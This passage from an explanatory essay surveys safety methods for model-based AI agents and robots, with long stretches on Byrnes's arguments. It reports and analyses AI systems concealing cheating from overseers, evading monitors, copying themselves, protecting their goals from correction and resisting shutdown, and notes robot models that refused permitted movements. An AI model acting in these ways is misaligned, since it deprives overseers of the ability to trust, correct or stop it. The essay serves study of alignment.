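Steering works without retraining, and developers can target it at a particular harm. But at $\alpha = 0.5$ the agent lost nearly half its points, while the training penalty reduced violations almost as much and lowered the score by only 7%. This is probably because an agent trained with the penalty can learn a different route to the points, whereas steering overrides single choices in a strategy that relied on them. A planner that includes predicted harm in its search can also look for a different route, though it may then find plans whose harm the classifier underestimates.

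Choices that avoided killing often involved more deception, because the games tended to offer deception as the milder alternative. When Mujtaba and colleagues reversed the steering on the agents trained with the penalty, harms such as killing and deception rose almost to the level of the agents trained only for points.

These classifiers had the advantage that every situation and choice was already in words. For most world-model agents, something would first have to translate the latent state into words, as FOREWARN does.

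### Screening tasks and giving orders

A language model can also apply written rules to what the robot is about to do. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed this approach in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). They had AI models add a hazard, such as a chainsaw on a table, to ordinary pictures from robots' cameras. A model then wrote good and bad instructions for the scene, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones. The researchers assembled these rules into constitutions, which a language model reads in its prompt. They also built ASIMOV, a benchmark that tests whether models can tell when an instruction is undesirable in a given context. Picking up the chainsaw, for example, may be fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler.

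The model's answers agreed with people's judgements 84.3% of the time with the best generated constitution, which was better than with human-written constitutions or none. Automatic amendments, which tended to make rules more general, raised one constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%. Even with the best constitution, the model disagreed with people in about one case in six, and the benchmark doesn't test whether a robot acts on its answers. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that yes-or-no judgements and tests of rule-following don't adequately show whether a model makes safe decisions.

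Google DeepMind has since extended the benchmark with ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a language model refuses unsafe commands to a robot, recognises impossible tasks and asks for help when uncertain (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, 2026). The company's current model for this role, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans a task and passes each step to a separate model that moves the robot. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model follows safety instructions better than its predecessor and other leading models, and that it stops a humanoid robot when a person comes near. It identified the moment of a key event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy. But the official model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), tells developers not to use the model for safety-critical work.

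Harm rates for language models that control robots were still high in late 2026. Zhu and colleagues tested six leading models on 92 simulated and 13 real tasks. The models caused harm or created a clear risk of it in 9% to 77% of runs. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip.

The researchers then added a written safety policy and three checks: one on the task, one on each action, and one on any step that is hard to undo, such as pouring. A fast model uses the camera images to give a safety score between 0 and 1, and the robot may proceed only if the score is above a threshold. Harm fell for all six models, and four caused none on the real robot, though this could partly be luck because there were only 13 real tasks.

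These checks treat the planner as a black box, so developers could use them with a model-based planner. However, the judge must be able to interpret each proposal. It can assess "move the cup to the left of the laptop", but not a list of joint angles unless it also has a video of the predicted movement. The judge must also be fast. Zhu and colleagues used a specialised model because GPT-6 Luna, a general-purpose model, took about 20 seconds per check.

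Language models don't always follow even precise rules. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) gave four small models five numerical rules for controlling a humanoid robot, such as a speed limit of 30% when a person is within a metre. In text-only sessions of 100 commands, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the rules rarely or never, but GPT-4o-mini broke them up to 13 times per session. Only Gemini consistently slowed the robot down when the rules allowed slow movement, while the others often refused to move it or made other mistakes.

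### What a number leaves out

Suppose a hospital wants its delivery robot to follow the rule "don't startle patients". A language model turns this rule into a penalty of 5 each time the robot passes within a metre of a person at more than half a metre per second. The robot also receives a reward of 1 for each delivery.

The cost function covers speed and distance but not the reason for the rule. A robot that approaches a patient from behind at 0.4 metres per second receives no penalty, although it may frighten them badly. If a patient sees the robot and waves it past, it receives a penalty of 5 even though it has startled nobody. More conditions would help, but some depend on facts that the latent state may not contain, such as whether the patient is asleep. Kutasov's experiments suggest that reasons, which a cost function leaves out, are the part of a principle that generalises best.

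The conversion also turns a prohibition into a penalty that enough reward can outweigh. If rushing past one patient lets the robot make six more deliveries, it gains 6 and loses 5, for a net gain of 1. Raising the penalty to 50 only increases the number of deliveries needed to outweigh it. A strict limit prevents this trade-off, but the robot might then refuse to enter a crowded ward with urgent medicine, where the hospital would surely want an exception.

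Bajrami and colleagues suggest using simple programs to enforce rules with clear thresholds, such as stopping when a person is within half a metre, and language models to handle rules that depend on context, such as not handing someone a tool blade-first. For a planner, this means a language model would judge the task and the main steps against the original wording of the rules, while the costs and fixed limits would govern the many small movements in between.

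## Would these methods hold for much more capable model-based agents?

Nobody can test these methods on much more capable agents yet, because no model-based agent can run a company or a research programme by itself. Behavioural tests and many interpretability tools would probably still help with agents about as capable as skilled people. There is no good evidence that any published way of setting an agent's goals would be safe if the agent could plan much better than its developers.

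Two prominent researchers are trying to build such agents anyway. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, now runs Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company wants to use reinforcement learning to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Fortune, 2026). Its planned system would learn without pretraining or imitation, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, which Huang and Lin wrote on behalf of an investor. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund that has also invested, says the system would learn continuously. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is building planners with learned world models at his company, AMI Labs.

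### Rewards from measured results

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, describe how such an agent might get its goals. They argue that human judgements limit what an agent can learn. A doctor who rates a health assistant's advice before anyone has followed it will mark down good advice that doctors don't yet recognise as good. Silver and Sutton would instead reward measured results, such as a user's resting heart rate, a student's exam marks or the strength of a new material.

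One signal alone would make a poor goal, so a neural network would combine many of them to suit what the user wants. In a simple version, the network gives each signal $x_i$ a weight $w_i$:

$$r_w(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

The agent learns to maximise this reward, while a slower process adjusts the weights to make users more satisfied with the agent's behaviour. Suppose a fitness assistant earns 1 point for every 1,000 steps its user takes and 1 point for every hour of sleep. A run at 5 a.m. adds 6,000 steps but cuts sleep by two hours, for a net gain of 4 points, so the assistant recommends it. The user complains of tiredness, and the network raises the weight on sleep to 4 points an hour. The same run now loses 2 points, so the assistant stops recommending it.

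This needs much less human data than an ordinary reward model, because people only have to correct the weights. It also lets them correct mistakes while the agent is working. Silver and Sutton give the example of an agent that makes paperclips. If people worry about how many it is making, the network can change the reward long before the agent uses up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton compare this to how people revise the goals they set for each other when they notice somebody gaming the system.

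Silver and Sutton acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. They also expect people to have fewer chances to intervene when an agent acts on its own for months, and they think its reasoning may be harder to interpret. They think human language is very unlikely to be the most efficient medium for thought. If an agent found a better medium and reasoned in that instead, a chain-of-thought monitor would have no text to check.

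Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replies that a capable agent could raise any of these signals in ways that nobody wants. It could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, drug the user to lengthen their sleep, or bribe an examiner. User feedback is also a signal, which the agent could raise by threatening the user. A clever method for choosing a combination of 100 signals doesn't help if maximising any combination of them would be dangerous.

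The first part of this reply is hard to dispute, because small agents have gamed so many simple rewards. Whether every combination would be dangerous depends on how much power the agent has over the people who give feedback. A fitness app can't force anybody to run, so complaints would probably correct its reward in the way Silver and Sutton expect. But an agent that could control what its users report would not receive those complaints. In an interview that Byrnes quotes, Silver said that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe will take an enormous amount of research.

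### Guardrails on every plan

LeCun's proposal relies on limits that the planner must respect. In a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) listed among his aims systems that are controllable and safe by design rather than by fine-tuning. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he contrasts this with language models, whose safety comes from fine-tuning.

He still held this view in 2026. In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University in April, he showed a planner that searches for actions to complete a task while guardrail costs apply to every predicted state along the way. A strict version of this, with a task cost $C$ and guardrails $G_j$, would be

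$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{n-1}} C(\hat z_n) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G_j(\hat z_t) \le 0 \ \text{ for every } j \text{ and } t$$

The guardrails also apply at several levels of detail. In LeCun's example of a trip from his New York office to Paris, a high-level planner chooses between a taxi and a train to the airport, and a lower-level planner works out how to get down to the street. Each planner has its own guardrails. AMI Labs' website also describes systems that plan sequences of actions subject to safety guardrails.

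This design has an advantage over fine-tuning. Fine-tuning trains a language model to refuse harmful requests, but a cleverly worded prompt can sometimes bypass that training. A user who gives LeCun's planner a different task changes $C$ but leaves every $G_j$ in place. Developers could also add a guardrail without retraining the agent. In simulations, SafeDreamer and SPOWL prevented most accidents by using predicted costs, which supports the general idea.

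The difficulty is in writing the guardrails, because somebody has to define harm as a function of the latent state. LeCun's lecture doesn't explain how to do this or how to test the result. A collision is fairly easy to define, but deception or an unfair advantage over somebody is much harder. Unless the guardrails are strict limits, enough reward could also outweigh them, as with the hospital robot's penalties.

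LeCun's preferred type of world model may make this harder because it predicts abstract representations and can ignore details that are irrelevant or unpredictable. A detail that is irrelevant to prediction may still be essential for safety. In the maze study, for example, a guardrail computed from the planner's latent state would have missed the block. More capable world models may represent more of what matters, but more capable planners would be better at finding states that a guardrail wrongly scores as safe.

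LeCun advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of model predictive control. He would keep reinforcement learning only for adjusting the world model or the critic when a plan doesn't turn out as predicted. This would not satisfy Byrnes, who is mainly concerned about any procedure that searches for the actions that best achieve an objective. Planning does this with or without reinforcement learning.

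### Does good behaviour depend on imitation?

Byrnes thinks today's language models are mostly as nice as they seem. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he attributes this to pretraining, which turns predictions of what a person would write directly into what the model writes, so the model picks up people's habits of politeness and honesty along with their skills.

Observation works differently for an agent that learns only from reward. Byrnes gives the example of an agent that watches someone queue for ice cream. The agent learns that people who queue get ice cream, but it will join the queue only if it already wants some. Similarly, an agent that watches people being kind learns what kindness achieves, and it will be kind whenever that serves its goals.

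He uses pie charts, which he calls oversimplified, to illustrate the effect of each training stage. Suppose 60% of a model's behaviour patterns after pretraining are kind and stay kind, 2% are treacherous, meaning kind only until betrayal is advantageous, and 38% are hostile or incoherent. Training on human preferences removes the 38%. It can't distinguish the other two groups, because they look the same, so both remain and the treacherous share rises only to about 3%. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks then favours whatever succeeds. If this makes the treacherous patterns ten times as common relative to the kind ones, their share rises to 25%. An agent that never imitated anyone would lack the initial 60%.

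Good evidence supports part of this argument. Anthropic's experiments with stories about well-behaved AIs showed that what a model learns to imitate clearly affects how it behaves. The benefits of Anthropic's constitution documents survived later reinforcement learning, but nobody knows how much more of it they would survive.

Models trained with heavy reinforcement learning give Byrnes some support too. In 2025, he cited user reports that reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier models. GPT-6 Astra's skill at evading monitors also fits his argument, but its testers had told it to evade them or to attack a decoy system. Those tests therefore show a growing ability to conceal things rather than a hidden wish to harm people. None of these results comes close to showing that such models are ruthless underneath.

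Byrnes (2026) expects that to change. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), he argues that, in practice, an AI can accomplish impressive things only by imitating people or by searching for actions that achieve its goals. He thinks imitation can't take an AI far beyond human knowledge, so superintelligence would have to come from this kind of search. He expects it to be ruthless whether developers start from a language model or from something new.

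Readers questioned both steps in the comments. One asked how Byrnes knows that there are only two ways. Another pointed out that people also learn from surprises, which involves neither imitation nor the pursuit of a goal. A third suggested that a model built on imitation might keep human-like goals even as reinforcement learning makes it more capable. AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving program, shows how small the human share of the data can become. According to Silver and Sutton, it started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more. But proving theorems doesn't involve being kind or cruel, so this example doesn't show what happens to a system's character.

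Byrnes's own theory gives some reason for hope. He believes that the human brain is a model-based reinforcement learner, and he thinks most people are not ruthless because the brain's reward function includes innate social drives. He guesses that these drives would take dozens to hundreds of lines of code. If he is right, an agent could be kind without imitating anyone, but nobody has worked out what the code should be.

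The argument applies fully to Ineffable's plans, which exclude imitation. It applies less fully to Dreamer 4 and many robots, which start by copying people, though copying key presses or gripper movements teaches much less about how to treat others than copying trillions of words does.

### Avoiding harm or avoiding detection

A reward that depends only on visible behaviour has a weakness that more training data may not remove. Suppose a harmful shortcut gains an agent $g$ points, and overseers who notice it impose a penalty of $c$. If they notice it with probability $p$, the shortcut is worth

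$$g - pc$$

With a gain of 1, a penalty of 10 and a 50% chance of detection, the shortcut is worth −4. The agent can do better by giving up the shortcut, which is worth 0, or by learning to hide it. If hiding it lowers the chance of detection to 2%, the shortcut is worth 0.8, so training favours concealment. A penalty of 100 would make the shortcut worth less than 0 again, but only until the agent got the chance of detection below 1%.

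Byrnes describes this as the difference between "don't do bad things" and "don't get caught doing bad things". A reward for visible behaviour can't distinguish the two, and he expects a powerful agent to learn the second. In a small example of this, OpenAI's coding model kept cheating, but the cheating was no longer mentioned in its reasoning.

The calculation shows which behaviour the reward favours, but agents don't always learn the behaviour that would score best. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that reinforcement learning might instead build up a collection of attractions and aversions, which is what many human values seem to be. An agent with a strong aversion to lying might not lie even when nobody could find out. Which kind of agent training would produce is an open empirical question, and researchers can help answer it by, for example, giving current agents a chance to cheat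 that appears to be unobserved.

Byrnes hopes to find a reward that also depends on what the agent is thinking, using something like an interpretability probe on the planning system, so that a plan to deceive someone would itself be unrewarding. He thinks human social instincts work in roughly this way. But training against a probe can teach an agent to form the same plans in a way the probe misses. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) warn against using a monitor as a training signal for this reason in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which presents Google DeepMind's strategy. Byrnes calls his approach unfinished, and it would need an answer to this problem before developers could rely on it.

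### When correction comes too late

A planner uses its value function to choose between plans and receives the real reward only after it has acted. For most mistakes, this delay does little harm. A delivery robot whose value function overrates a shortcut through a wet corridor will take it, slip, receive a low reward and lower its estimate. An agent that overrates copying itself to another company's computers may also receive a low reward, but lowering its estimate won't remove the copy.

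Byrnes therefore regards goal misgeneralisation as dangerous mainly when an agent acts irreversibly, such as by escaping, building another powerful AI, or editing the reward function, or when it deliberately avoids experiences that would change its goals. He compares such avoidance to people refusing an addictive drug that would be rewarding, because they predict that they would become addicted and don't want that. Some alcoholics go further and take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, so that their future rewards match their present goals. An agent might similarly protect its goals from its developers' corrections.

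This claim covers only some errors in the value function. Byrnes expects an agent that keeps learning to correct most of the others through experience, so he thinks researchers who work on language models worry about misgeneralisation in too many situations.

Parts of this mechanism already occur in today's agents, as the CoinRun experiments and Newt's inaccurate value function showed. In the rocks-and-diamonds example, the agent also avoided correction under one way of scoring plans but not under another. An agent that understands its own training well enough to carry out such a plan in the real world is still hypothetical, and nobody knows whether the safer design would still work for it.

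Requiring approval in advance would address irreversible acts more directly, and MONA does this by rewarding only steps that an overseer considers sensible. Byrnes thinks MONA is too limiting, because he agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful agents will need long-term goals. He points out that Silver and Sutton welcome effective strategies that people don't understand, while MONA's designers consider such strategies dangerous.

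### Would developers notice in time?

Today's developers deal with bad goals by trial and error. They train an agent, see what it does, change the reward or the environment, and train it again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for a while and to produce increasingly profitable agents. He thinks it will fail when an agent can predict that its developers will shut it down or change it if they see something they dislike. The agent would then plan to avoid being shut down or changed, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. Developers might see clumsy attempts at deception before then, but they would probably train those away and believe they had solved the problem.

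A commenter on the same post was more hopeful, and predicted that an agent that games its rewards would also game the rewards meant to make it more capable. It would write scientific papers that look convincing but contain no real discoveries, and its progress would stall until researchers found a general solution. That solution could also help with alignment.

Byrnes replied that developers could avoid this with a simple reward button. An owner could tell an agent to earn a billion dollars, wait a year to check that the money is real and legally earned, and only then press the button. This would work until the agent was able to seize the button. The agent would also have to learn from very rare rewards, which Byrnes expects any highly capable agent to do. The commenter doubted that an owner could safely leave an agent alone for that long, since an agent that can earn a billion dollars may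 well be able to take control of the button.

Neither prediction has been tested at the relevant level of capability. Another commenter explained more clearly than either side that the danger depends on when rewards stop working. If they stop working before AI can automate AI research, developers will have to fix them to make further progress. If they keep working well beyond that point, AI may be able to help with alignment before they fail. The dangerous case is that they stop working when AI can speed up the development of new AI but can't yet be relied on for alignment research.

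Shah and colleagues also rely on the assumption that AI capabilities won't jump suddenly when computing power and research effort grow gradually, so developers can test their methods and find wrong assumptions as they go. They don't assume that progress will be slow. Gradual progress would help much less if agents began to hide their goals along the way, because test results would then look better just as the risk increased.

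### Agents that keep learning

Most tests rely on a system staying roughly the same after release. A highly capable agent that learns for years would acquire new concepts and consider options that it didn't have during testing. Byrnes argues that even if its intentions were good at first, it would become a different agent as it ran.

Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment in which millions of AIs are sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, to see whether they produce new sciences and technologies, as people have since prehistoric times. They would need to generate ideas, keep the good ones and build on them. Some objective would have to determine which ideas were good, or errors would accumulate. Byrnes thinks this objective would gradually replace the influence of human text. He doesn't believe language models could make this kind of progress at all, and a language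 model solving a single open problem, however hard, would not be enough to refute him.

The strongest reply came from a commenter on Byrnes's 2026 post, who thinks it more likely than not that character training could keep such a system nice. If the original training counts as one unit of data and each year of learning adds another, the original makes up only a tenth of the total after nine years. But if developers devote a tenth of each new unit to character training, it will remain a tenth of the new material however long the system keeps learning. The commenter also expects existing values to affect what a system learns. People interpret new experiences through their values, which often reinforces those values, and an AI could check each update against its existing character.

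Byrnes remains sceptical that this would hold up through unlimited learning. The share of training data of a given kind is a poor guide to its influence, since a small amount of the right training can change a model a great deal, as Anthropic's advice data did. A small amount of bad training could do the same. Developers could test the commenter's idea now by letting a language model learn for a long time and measuring whether its character drifts. The results would be less relevant to an agent like Ineffable's, which would have no character from pretraining to preserve.

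Developers of existing model-based agents already have to consider this. A fleet of robots that keeps updating its policy can start behaving in ways its safety tests didn't cover, so developers would have to repeat the tests regularly or stop the learning.

### Weaker AIs as supervisors

People may not be able to judge the decisions of an agent that knows much more than they do. DeepMind's strategy therefore uses *amplified oversight*, in which AI systems help people to judge other AI systems. To save resources, a monitor that needs little compute would check most outputs and pass on only the most suspicious ones for careful review.

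In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes raises three objections to using a trustworthy AI to supervise another AI. First, developers need a trustworthy AI, and he doesn't know how to make even a weak AI of the new type trustworthy. Second, the supervisor's own goals may change as it works, because it has to learn the same new concepts that might have changed the goals of the AI it supervises. Third, spot checks may be nearly useless when an agent has learned a lot on the job. Suppose an agent has spent six months building a company. A supervisor that reviews one decision in 1,000 lacks the knowledge the agent gained in that time, and might have to repeat most of the project to judge that decision.

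The last objection is convincing for decisions whose quality depends on a long history, but weaker when the result is easy to check. Byrnes himself notes that people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. He doesn't think this helps with alignment research, where people have disagreed for years about which arguments are correct, and where an AI could learn to be persuasive instead of right. The commenter who debated the reward button with him thinks checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one, and is therefore more optimistic.

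Language models might provide the trustworthy starting point. In June 2025, Byrnes considered them basically fine but not competent enough to make a huge difference. They have since become much more capable but also harder to monitor, so developers may have less reason to trust the models that are most useful as supervisors.

### What could still carry over

Some alignment researchers expect much of the work on language models to remain useful even if the first dangerous AI is not a language model. Behavioural tests could still be useful, and the software that runs and analyses them could stay largely the same. They are also more hopeful about sparse autoencoders than the results on language models might suggest. Any general agent, whatever its architecture, needs only a small part of its knowledge for a given task, and a few active parts are easier to follow than thousands.

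Experimental designs may carry over best. In one design, researchers train a model to pursue a hidden goal, and other teams try to discover it. In another, researchers let a model learn to cheat in flawed training environments and see whether it misbehaves elsewhere. Both would work on a model-based agent if researchers could train it to do specific things. The findings from language models might not transfer. A questionnaire that identifies language models prone to flattery might predict nothing about a planner, and artificially trained bad behaviour might differ from the kind that arises naturally.

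Language models could also help build the new agents by writing their training environments, checking their code and running the experiments. Aligning language models therefore matters even to people who expect a different kind of AI to replace them. A language model with bad goals could pass those goals on to its successors or sabotage the work. One that is merely careless could declare a successor safe without good evidence. Better language models would also speed up development of the new agents, so the net benefit is uncertain.

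This case conflicts only partly with Byrnes's, because it assumes agents at least as powerful as today's language models but not vastly superhuman, and Byrnes agrees that the usual methods will work for some time. The two cases differ on whether success with those agents would help much with the more capable ones that follow.

DeepMind's strategy leaves the same gap. In it, Shah and colleagues assume that AI will keep developing within the current paradigm, which they define partly by "the central role of learning and search" in turning computing power and data into capabilities. Their examples include both large language models and the 2016 version of AlphaGo, which combined reinforcement learning with search, so model-based agents fit the definition. They conclude from this definition that developers need an accurate signal of whether an action is good or bad, and that signal is as necessary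 for a planner as for a chatbot.

The strategy's scope is narrower than this definition. It covers foundation models (large models trained on broad data) up to the level of the top 1% of skilled adults on non-physical tasks. Byrnes is most concerned about goal drift and the new risks of superintelligence, which Shah and colleagues leave to future research. They considered a paradigm change unlikely, partly because they saw no mature alternative and because existing methods had a large lead in expertise and investment. They write that many of their plans would no longer be appropriate if one did occur. An agent that learned everything from its own experience, with no pretraining, could represent such a change even if it still relied on learning and search.
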